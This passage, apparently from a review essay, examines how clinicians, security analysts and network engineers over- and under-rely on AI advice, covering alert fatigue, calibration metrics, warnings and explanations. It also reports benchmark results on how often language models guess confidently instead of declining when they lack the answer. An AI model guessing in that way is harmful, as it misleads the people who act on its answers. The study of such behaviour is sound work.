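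The risk of wrong advice doesn't justify keeping AI away from beginners. In Kim's study, the AI raised the share of real aneurysms that residents found from 69% to 100%. If a hospital removed the AI to prevent needless follow-up scans, its residents would miss more aneurysms. The hospital could instead have a specialist check the AI findings that residents accept.

### Security analysts and network engineers

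Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) warn in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* that as a security operations center (SOC) automates more of its work, analysts become more likely to over-rely on the automation and stop checking its verdicts. The warning does not include an estimate of how often this leads to mistakes.

Hagen, Øverlier and Helkala (2025) interviewed 19 cybersecurity professionals about trust in AI tools and reported automation bias at 47% and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, at 37%. These percentages are shares of the interviewees, not error rates. They correspond to nine and seven people, probably those whose interviews raised or showed signs of each bias.

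To measure how often analysts accept wrong AI advice, a study would have to give them alerts with known answers, include some wrong advice and count how often they followed it. Interviews do none of this, so the 47% does not mean that analysts accept 47% of wrong verdicts, or even that nine analysts would accept one. The same study reports that 65% of analysts were sceptical of AI alerts, but no whole number of people out of 19 gives 65%, so that figure may have a different denominator. Widespread scepticism fits other accounts of analysts who still distrust their tools.

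Bono's phishing trial is much better evidence because it had a comparison group working unaided. Analysts who saw the false all-clear missed the threat 29 percentage points more often than that group. Taib's readers did 32 points worse on cancers the AI had missed. The two figures are probably close by coincidence, since the tasks have little in common, but in both studies experienced professionals missed dangers they would often have caught alone.

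The medical results apply to telecom only by analogy. The study of a chatbot at Interop Tokyo recorded whether engineers found its answers helpful, but not whether wrong answers changed their decisions. Engineers may learn from an AI's mistakes faster than doctors do because they get feedback sooner, although a network change can appear to work and still leave a fault that emerges only when a backup link is needed.

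An operator could use a simulated network to test safely how wrong AI advice affects its engineers. One group would review routing changes proposed by an AI, a few of them subtly wrong, while a second group planned the same changes without AI. Comparing the two groups on the changes the AI got wrong would show how many faults its advice introduced. Showing some engineers the same proposals under a colleague's name would also show whether it mattered that the advice came from an AI.

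## Ignored alerts, unused tools and lasting distrust

People can also rely too little on automation. They dismiss correct alerts, abandon tools that would have helped them, or keep distrusting a system after it has improved. Parasuraman and Riley called this disuse. It often looks the same whether the cause is distrust, lack of time or an awkward tool. Some scepticism is reasonable, because even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts.

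### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are attacks. It flags 99% of the attacks and mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless events. On an average day it flags 9.9 attacks and 99.9 harmless events, so only about 9% of its alerts are real. An analyst is therefore right to assume that any one alert is probably false, even though the detector classifies 99% of events correctly.

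Catching more attacks would hardly change the share of alerts that are real. A detector that flagged all 10 attacks would still raise about 100 false alarms, so 9.1% of its alerts would be real. Reducing false positives from 1% of harmless events to 0.1% would raise the share to about 50%. Judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while neglecting how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson drew attention to the problem in a 2000 paper on intrusion detection, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) discusses it again.

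An alert that is probably false can still be worth investigating. In the laptop example, a missed intruder costs 20,000 dollars, so ignoring an alert with a 9% chance of being real would cost 1,800 dollars on average, while reviewing it costs 15 dollars. The analyst should therefore investigate all of the day's alerts, about 110 in total, even though each one is probably false.

### How false alarms weaken the response to real ones

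Each false alarm gives a security analyst more reason to expect that the next check will find nothing, so they may look less carefully or demand stronger evidence before acting. Real attacks then get the same brief look as other alerts. Security teams call this alert fatigue.

*Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes software for running experiments on security analysts, reports that often more than 95% of the alarms from intrusion detection systems are false. It cites research in which operators performed worse when real events were rare and false alarms were common.

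*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises two earlier experiments. In one, people became worse at detecting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. In the other, from 2012, Dutt and colleagues trained two groups to judge simulated alarms, of which 52% were real for one group and 12% for the other. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had seen fewer real alarms in training caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms.

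Those participants were worse at telling real attacks from false alarms, probably because they had seen fewer real attacks to learn from. Greater reluctance to call an alarm real doesn't fully explain their results, because that alone would have led them to raise fewer false alarms. A long run of false alarms may therefore make analysts less skilled as well as less patient.

Teams also add exclusions that stop the detector from flagging whatever keeps causing false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exclusions accumulate and persist in repositories of detection rules. An exclusion that made sense for a program that triggered false alarms could later hide an attack that uses the same program.

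### How many alerts go unread

The best figures on alert load come from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues, which analysed 115 million network alerts logged at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre. Its nine-person SOC received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day between 2018 and 2022, although software handled some of them automatically. About 0.01% of the SOC's alerts had any link to a successful attack.

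Many of the rest were not detector errors. At least 27% recorded attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, in which the detector correctly flags something the organisation has decided to accept, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. A more accurate detector would still raise these alerts unless someone configured it to allow the exception.

Four of the 11 successful attacks in that period could not have been detected even by reading every network alert. These figures come from one SOC with an unusually open network, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

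Most other figures come from surveys that security companies paid for. The global study that Mohsin and colleagues cite on ignored alerts appears to be a survey by Vectra AI, which sells threat detection. BetaNews' *71 percent of organizations may have been breached and not know it* reports the same figures from that survey, and Security Magazine's *90% of SOC analysts believe current threat detection tools are effective* (2023) dates it to July 2023.

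Three newer surveys had quite different results. Techzine covers Vectra AI's latest survey. The Ponemon Institute ran another for Crogl, which sells AI for security operations. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes that survey, and CIO Dive gives its sample size. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports on the third, by Prophet Security.

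| Survey | Respondents | Alerts a day | Left uninvestigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI, 2023 | Over 2,000 | 4,484 | 67% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% |
| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 | 649 | 4,330 | 63% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | 250 | More than 500 at over a quarter of organisations | 28% |

The surveys probably measure different things. In the Ponemon survey, an average of seven staff investigated 37% of 4,330 daily alerts, or about 230 each. That allows about two minutes per alert in an eight-hour shift, whereas Prophet Security's respondents put the average investigation at 75 minutes. A few very large organisations could also raise an average. Together, the surveys support the claim that many SOCs leave a large share of alerts unread, but they do not establish a precise figure.

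Prophet Security found that 60% of respondents had seen an uninvestigated alert turn into a serious incident. A single such case among hundreds of thousands of alerts would be enough for a respondent to say yes, so the figure doesn't measure how dangerous a typical ignored alert is.

Analysts may leave alerts unread because they lack time, even if they trust them. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a commercially sponsored paper, calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. A team of seven would have to leave most of them unread even if it trusted every one.

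Practical obstacles also keep AI out of SOCs. Half of the respondents to the Ponemon survey cited difficulty fitting it into existing workflows, and 49% said their data was too scattered. About 45% of SOC environments ran on networks with no outside connection, where analysts can't use cloud-based AI even if they trust it. 61% of respondents were highly concerned that AI suppliers would train on their security data, which could reveal weak points to an attacker. Analysts could have this concern about a supplier even if they trusted its AI's verdicts.

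### Early mistakes and lasting scepticism

Distrust may begin with an AI's first few recommendations. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people triage a sequence of alerts in a simulated SOC, with an AI recommending a severity rating for each one. Some alerts were clearly harmless, some clearly malicious, and others ambiguous or misleading. The AI's advice was sometimes wrong.

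Participants who received wrong advice early tended to stay sceptical. They kept checking by hand and often overrode the AI, even when its later advice was correct. Those who received a run of correct advice early often came to accept the AI's advice almost automatically. Trust was more likely to change after a serious failure than after gradual improvement.

The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The methods section does not give the number of participants, and not all of them were professional analysts. Malamas and Koutras also report that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet they compare people who saw early errors with people who saw early successes. Perhaps the sceptics noticed an early error that the others missed. If so, they may have been more careful from the start and would have overridden the AI more often anyway. Showing the errors early to a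 random half of participants and late to the rest would separate the two explanations.

Scepticism is also easier to correct than accepting everything. An analyst who checks every recommendation can see how often the AI is right, and so has reason to check less, while one who accepts them all may never find out about an error. That favours scepticism if a SOC has to start analysts off with one of these habits, although checking takes more time.

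Choudhury and colleagues found that nurses' and physicians' trust in one recommendation carried over modestly to the next. Each extra point of trust on the seven-point scale went with about a quarter of a point more trust in the next recommendation. Participants received feedback after every case, which may have helped them judge each recommendation separately, so the carry-over could be stronger in a SOC without such feedback.

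Many security analysts would rather not share decisions with an AI. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of responding to an incident. The analysts favoured either fully human or fully automated handling over anything in between.

The analysts' dislike of sharing tasks with AI isn't general distrust, because full automation was one of the two options they liked. They may dislike sharing a task because they have to check what the AI did and still answer for the result. The survey suggests that analysts least want the usual arrangement, in which the AI recommends and a person approves. It recorded preferences, so it doesn't show that analysts perform worse when they share a task. Tilbury and Flowerday advise introducing automation gradually to encourage acceptance.

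### The AI stethoscope that most practices abandoned or rarely used

In healthcare, the TRICORDER trial shows how a tool can go unused without anyone rejecting its advice. Researchers randomly assigned 96 general practices in Britain's National Health Service to receive an AI stethoscope and another 109 to carry on as usual. The stethoscope records the heart's sounds and electrical signals, which AI then checks for signs of heart failure, valve disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians used the device at their own discretion, according to the trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*.

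The trial missed its main goal of detecting more heart failure. Practices with the device diagnosed it at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), as the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The interval includes an increase of at most about 2%. The device also made no difference to whether patients were diagnosed in the community or in hospital.

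Patients whom doctors examined with the device, however, were more likely than similar patients at the other practices to be diagnosed with heart failure (2.33 times as likely, 1.28 to 4.26), atrial fibrillation (3.45 times, 2.24 to 5.32) and valve disease (1.92 times, 1.09 to 3.40).

This second comparison is weaker evidence because patients were not randomly assigned to be examined. Doctors presumably used the device when they already suspected a heart problem, and such patients would have had more diagnoses even without it. A commenter on StatsChat quotes the published paper as saying that the examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease. The researchers chose similar patients for comparison, but they could match them only on what the records contained, and could link records for only about half of the examined patients.

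Low use explains part of the gap between the two results. Doctors examined 12,725 patients with the device, fewer than 2% of the more than 700,000 registered at those practices. If these patients would normally have accounted for 2% of heart failure diagnoses, multiplying their rate by 2.33 would have raised the total by less than 3%, too little for the trial to detect reliably. But people with symptoms should account for more than 2% of diagnoses. If they accounted for 5%, the total would have risen by nearly 7%, which is hard to reconcile with the randomised result. The device may well help, but probably by less than the comparison among users suggests.

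After 12 months, 70% of the practices with the AI stethoscope had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. In *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, Pillay reports that nearly 40% had stopped entirely and that five practices made 34% of all recordings.

Clinicians gave mainly practical reasons. One of the trial's lead researchers told Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that the device added steps to appointments and fit poorly with electronic records. Pillay reports that clinicians had to enter results by hand, and that they ranked a connection to the records above financial incentives as a way to increase use. Distrust may also have contributed. Two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have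 it, so a doctor who used it regularly would have seen many false warnings.

An earlier American trial suggests that better integration helps. It gave some of 120 primary care teams an AI that checks electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Pillay reports that the AI's findings appeared automatically in the patient's record and that nearly all the teams used it. Diagnoses rose from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients, according to *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*. The device, the patients and the condition all differed from TRICORDER's, so integration may not be the whole explanation.

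### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Doctors can also disregard an AI that is already on their screen. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. The dermatologists, who averaged 15 years' experience, first rated each image on their own and could revise their rating after seeing the AI's. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time.

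Dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10%. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but would have reached 79% if they had copied the AI every time.

When the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 86%. They also kept their wrong answers 90% of the time when the AI was right, so the high RSR mostly reflects a reluctance to change any answer rather than good judgement.

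The scoring slightly exaggerates that reluctance. Ratings ran from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and anything from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion in response to the advice was still marked wrong. Even so, the average weight of advice was only about 0.1, compared with 0.44 for the AI's estimates in the study of pathology experts.

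The dermatologists kept a wrong answer when the AI offered the right one in 1,245 cases, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 82. They did not learn how the AI had done on each image until the end, so they could not discover as they worked that it was more accurate than they were. Those with more experience relied on it less.

Some dermatologists may also hold AI to a standard that few colleagues would meet. In the Australian survey *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 24.6% of respondents were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer and 39.4% were not. About 30% said they would accept AI as a diagnostic aid only if its error rate matched that of the best-performing dermatologist. An AI that outperformed most dermatologists but not the best would fall short of that standard, even though it could still improve most dermatologists' decisions.

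### What holds back closed loops in telecom

Telecom operators face the choice on a larger scale when they decide whether a closed loop may change a live network without approval. Old systems came up most often at FutureNet World 2026, an industry conference in London. Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) quotes several speakers on the subject, but most work for companies that sell replacements.

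Telecom operators keep records of equipment, orders and faults in many separate systems, some decades old. White, of the software supplier Netcracker, warned that when these records don't match, AI agents receive incorrect information. An engineer is right to refuse to let an agent reroute traffic based on inaccurate records, however capable the agent is.

Replacing the old systems is expensive, slow and risky, so many operators keep them and add AI on top. Chua, an industry analyst, considers this a sensible way to gain something now and replace parts later. Anderson, of the supplier Blue Planet, objects that the added AI still has to work with scattered data. Anderson also said that one very large North American carrier privately puts itself between Levels 1 and 2, while operators in general publicly claim to be between Levels 3 and 4.

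Operators would remain cautious even with perfect data. A conference speaker, apparently Telenor's acting technology chief, Cathal Kennedy, said that much of the industry's work is mission critical and that people must always be able to oversee and change the network. Di Piazza, also of Blue Planet, argued that operators could validate older machine-learning systems over time, but must build trust again for AI that writes network configurations and acts on them. This is reasonable because an older system's record is weak evidence of how a new one will fail.

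TM Forum has a project on trust in Level 4 and describes a lack of confidence in AI-driven operations as one of the core barriers to adoption. The failures it lists are invented information, incorrect commands to other software and actions outside set limits. Any of these could interrupt service, so part of the distrust it describes is ordinary caution about untested systems.

The project draws on the Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which uses AI agents to manage faults in the parts of its network that produce 80% of incidents. The operator reports 20% faster repairs and 20% fewer major incidents, but it had no comparison group. The published results also don't include how often the agents chose a wrong fix, which an engineer would need to know to decide how far to trust them.

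Neither source measures how often engineers refuse good changes from a system with reliable data, which would be the clearest sign of distrust. An operator could measure this by asking engineers to record a reason for each refusal, then testing the refused changes on a simulated network. If many fail, the engineers were right and the data or the AI needs work. The engineers may be too sceptical if nearly all succeed, unless the few bad changes they stopped would have done great damage.

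## Confidence scores, explanations and warnings shown to reviewers

Right and wrong recommendations often look the same on a reviewer's screen. Designers add confidence scores, explanations or warnings to help reviewers tell them apart. These improve decisions only if they differ between right and wrong recommendations and reviewers notice the difference.

### What a confidence score should mean

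To check a model's confidence calibration, an evaluator groups past cases by the confidence the model stated and counts how often it was right in each group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 security alerts.

| Stated confidence | Alerts | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 |

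A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert a_k-s_k\rvert$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of cases in group $k$, $N$ the total, $a_k$ the actual accuracy and $s_k$ the stated confidence. The ECE in the example is 7.5 percentage points. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is widest at the top of the scale, where it probably does the most harm. Under the earlier rule for laptops, the AI should act alone when it has more than a 91.5% chance of being right. A SOC that trusted the stated 95% would let the AI act alone, although it is right in only 85% of those cases.

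A low ECE does not make a score useful. A model that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and reports 90% confidence every time has an ECE of zero, but its score gives a reviewer no help in finding the 100 mistakes. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence $s_i$ and the result $o_i$, which is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong:

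$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the model that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.09. Suppose another model is also right in 900 of 1,000 cases, but reports 99% confidence in 800 cases and 54% in the other 200, and is right at those rates. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is about 0.058. A reviewer who checked only the 200 lower-confidence cases would see 92 of the model's 100 mistakes.

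### Calibrated overall but not for every group

A model can be calibrated across all its cases but badly overconfident about some of them, because underconfidence about others cancels it out. Suppose an AI reports 95% confidence that each of 1,000 laptops is compromised, and is right about 950 of them. It is right about 882 (98%) of the 900 laptops that show signs of familiar malware, but only 68 (68%) of the 100 that show signs of a newer technique.

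The SOC would automatically isolate all 1,000 laptops because 95% is above its threshold. For the newer technique, mistakes would then cost an average of $64 per laptop, compared with $17 for having an analyst check first. The overall figures would not show this problem.

The same can happen to a hospital whose scanner differs from those in the model's tests, or to a network region with older equipment. A supplier's calibration figure, averaged over many customers, is therefore weak evidence about any one of them. The remedy is to calculate calibration separately for each hospital, attack type or region, but small groups give imprecise results. With 100 laptops, the 68% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. With 20 laptops, it would be about 20 points. A new type of attack has no past cases from which to calculate calibration.

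### How language models express confidence

A tumour-detection classifier usually produces a score for each image, but a language model's confidence is harder to extract. The model's answer can include a confidence percentage or hedged wording. Developers can also calculate the probability the model assigned to the words in its answer, or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

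None of these scores is automatically calibrated. A stated percentage is itself generated text, so someone has to compare it with actual results, as in the table of alerts. The probability of the words depends partly on phrasing, since the same diagnosis can be written in many ways. Agreement between repeated answers measures consistency, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

Fluency is a particularly poor guide to whether an AI's advice is correct. A language model can describe a wrong diagnosis in the same orderly, technical prose as a right one, because it can write well without having the facts of the case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls this a "fluency trap" in its summary of the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which flawed advice lowered physicians' scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that assured language increases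 automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of doctors the same wrong diagnosis, worded confidently for one group and hesitantly for the other.

Developers may also have encouraged unwarranted confidence through the tests they use. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) cite researchers who argue that most benchmarks reward guessing. On a test that counts only right answers, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains by guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as admitting ignorance.

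### How often leading models guess

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed their test to remove that incentive. Its short factual questions cover fields such as health, law and software engineering, and only an expert would know the answers. One question requires the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no documents or search tools and are told to answer only if confident. Another model then marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

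A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining scores nothing, so a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The company also publishes what it calls the hallucination rate:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

This is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't get right, so it measures how often the model guesses when it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and the company's other results from October and November 2026 show very large differences. The effort setting controls how much computation a model uses before it answers.

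| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | About 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 follows from its other results. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% incorrectly. That is 57% of the 21% it did not get right.

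Fable also had the highest accuracy and net score of any model on the test. It often guesses when it lacks the correct answer, but it answers most questions correctly. About 13% of its answers were wrong, assuming few were only partly right. A hypothetical model with 50% accuracy and a guessing rate of 4% would be wrong in only about 4% of its answers, but would decline nearly half the questions. That model would suit a hospital pharmacist who can look up whatever it declines to answer. Fable might be better for someone who will check every answer anyway.

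A low guessing rate therefore doesn't show that a model knows much. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Rates can also change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the September figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones in the table. The revised test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

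Other tests give very different results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its own hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%. A hospital can't compare two suppliers' figures unless they come from the same test.

The Artificial Analysis test also does not measure confidence calibration in the strict sense, because models answer or decline without stating a probability. And it does not measure how a model performs when it can read a patient's record, a SOC's logs or a router's configuration. A model that guesses at the properties of coal coke might report a log's contents accurately or misread them just as confidently. A buyer would have to test this on its own records, including some that lack the answer, to see whether the model notices.

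### A trial of colour-coded warnings

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, published June 2026) is a randomised trial of whether warnings protect doctors from a language model's mistakes. As in their first trial, AI-trained physicians diagnosed six fictional patients, but this time all 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the patients.

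One group of physicians saw two extra pieces of information. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation had its own accuracy rating and a red, orange or green signal. The other group saw only the recommendations.

According to the trial's registry record, the colour of the signal depended on confidence ratings from three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each model rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 95%, 70% and 60% would average 75% and produce a red signal.

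Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), on a measure much like the first trial's. The warnings probably helped, but the true benefit could be small.

The 7.6 points are an average over three cases with wrong advice and three with correct advice, so they don't measure the effect on either group. If the warnings made no difference when the advice was correct, they must have raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. But the warnings may also have led some physicians to reject correct advice. If that lowered scores on those cases by five points, the gain on the cases with wrong advice would be about 20.

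That loss would matter much more in a hospital than in the trial, because half of the trial's advice was wrong. Suppose only 10% of an AI's advice is wrong, and the warnings raise scores by 20 points when the advice is wrong but lower them by five when it is right. Average scores would then fall by 2.5 points. Before adopting the warnings, a hospital would need separate measurements of their effect when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

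The figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every patient, so it can make a physician more cautious but can't show which recommendation is wrong. The colours can show this if the ratings behind them are good. The trial tested the figure and the colours together, so measuring their separate effects would require further groups that saw only one of them.

The colours may also have worked better than they would in practice. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's answers themselves, so other models had a fair chance of spotting them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one and rate the wrong answer highly. GPT-5.1 would in effect be rating its own work. A stronger test would use mistakes the AI made itself and report how many received each colour.

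### Explanations for security analysts

Reviewers also have limited attention for warnings and confidence scores. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 people who work in SOCs and interviewed 24 about the explanations that AI tools give for security alerts. The interviewees rarely mentioned using fields that show how uncertain a prediction is. They wanted a short summary, the evidence and a recommended next step. One SOC manager, discussing an AI's 92% confidence score for a phishing alert, wanted "some context about how that percentage was generated".

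Participants were also willing to accept less accurate AI outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is worrying because an AI can cite relevant evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. For example, it might cite a real login from abroad as evidence that an attacker has stolen an employee's password, when the employee is on holiday.

Rastogi and colleagues recorded what analysts said about explanations, partly in response to screenshots and sample texts, but did not count how often an explanation led anyone to accept a wrong verdict. They recruited some participants by asking people to forward the invitation, so the sample may not be typical. They propose varying the detail by role, with a brief summary for the analyst who sorts incoming alerts and the full reasoning for a specialist who investigates later.

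Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, measured decisions. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. Each judged 16 simulated alerts with an AI's recommendation, four with each of these styles of explanation:

- a bar showing the AI's confidence
- two or three sentences of written reasons
- a "what if" panel, stating for example that the alert would have had lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats
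- a confidence bar with written reasons that participants could open

| | Confidence bar | Written reasons | "What if" panel | Bar with optional reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts judged correctly | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload, 0 to 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score, 0 to 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

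The confidence bar with optional reasons and the "what if" panel both did significantly better than a confidence bar or written reasons alone, but did not differ significantly from each other. The "what if" panel took the most time and effort. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

Each accuracy figure comes from 96 judgements, with 24 people judging four alerts per style. The gap between 65% and 82% is about 17 correct judgements, which is encouraging but could be quite different in a larger study. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes the results as preliminary.

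No participant saw the AI's recommendation without an explanation, so the experiment can compare explanations but can't show that any of them is better than none. Rajhans also did not separate the alerts on which the AI was right from those on which it was wrong, so the higher accuracy could come from accepting more good advice, rejecting more bad advice, or both. The trust score, which the study calls "trust calibration", comes from a questionnaire on trust in automation. A higher score means more trust, whether or not that trust was warranted.

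### Telling people about a model's limits

Organisations can also describe an AI's weaknesses before anyone uses it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, published in May 2026, tested this with 418 members of the British public who judged an AI's assessments of moles and other skin lesions. It randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of an introduction. One had no examples, and three had examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth had both kinds and also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction.

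Each person then looked at 15 cases, each shown with the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. The reliability score measured how closely the image resembled the AI's training images. The two scores could conflict, as when a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 came with a reliability score of 11. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was.

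The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's actual performance. Relative to the introduction with no examples, the description of limits made a significant difference in three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. It made no significant difference to scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the AI after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. Whether the examples showed the AI at its most or least confident did not matter either.

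This is modest support for stating limits. The participants were not doctors, and they rated predictions without deciding what to do about a patient. They also barely distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, so the three ratings measured almost the same thing.

In the study, the cases people saw appeared to matter more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. But part of that difference comes from how the gap is calculated. The AI did better on some sets than others, so the same trust rating could be close to its performance on one set and far from it on another. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%.

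People's trust in the AI also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They never found out whether a prediction was right, so they had little to learn from. A hospital may see equally little improvement if it describes an AI's limits to doctors on the first day but never tells them whether its predictions were right.

A description of limits is probably more useful when it appears with the case it applies to. A doctor who has been told that a system can be unreliable on blurred images has to remember the warning and notice the blur, which is much harder than reading a message on the blurred image itself. Rajhans recommends warnings of this kind for security tools, such as a note that the AI's training data did not include a particular type of device.

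### When an explanation helps people check

An explanation helps a reviewer check advice if wrong advice tends to come with an explanation that fails the check. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and cites a log entry for every verdict. The analyst looks up the entry and finds that it exists and supports the verdict in 95% of cases where the AI is right, but only 20% of cases where it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI is right is

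$$\frac{0.9\times0.95}{0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.2}\approx 98\%$$

when the entry supports the verdict. When it doesn't, the chance falls to 36%. A quick lookup has separated the cases that deserve acceptance from those that need investigation.

Now suppose the AI writes an explanation that sounds sensible whether its verdict is right or wrong. The analyst finds it convincing 95% of the time in both cases, so the chance that the AI is right is still 90% after reading it. An analyst who feels more certain at that point has no more evidence that the verdict is correct.

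In signal detection terms, a useful explanation raises $d'$, the reviewer's ability to tell right advice from wrong, while a purely persuasive one only raises the threshold for overriding. The reviewer described earlier overrides 70% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. A purely persuasive explanation might reduce those figures to 50% and 4%, leaving $d'$ at about 1.8. The reviewer would accept more right advice and look more efficient, but would also miss more errors. A useful explanation might raise overrides of wrong advice to 85% without increasing overrides of right advice.

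The explanations in Benk and Miller's word puzzles look more like persuasion, because they moved people's threshold without significantly improving $d'$. By contrast, the SOC analysts checked an AI assistant's lookups against screenshots. Mixing persuasive and checkable explanations may partly account for the conflicting results in the review of 22 reliance experiments.

Checking an AI's verdict also has to take less work than redoing the task. A two-page explanation is little use to a reviewer who has less than a minute per email. The "what if" panel in Rajhans's study is promising because it directs the analyst to a single fact, such as whether an address is on the threat list. But the panel shows how the AI decides, and the list itself can be wrong. Even a correct lookup confirms only the evidence in the explanation, so an explanation offers little protection when the AI has missed something.

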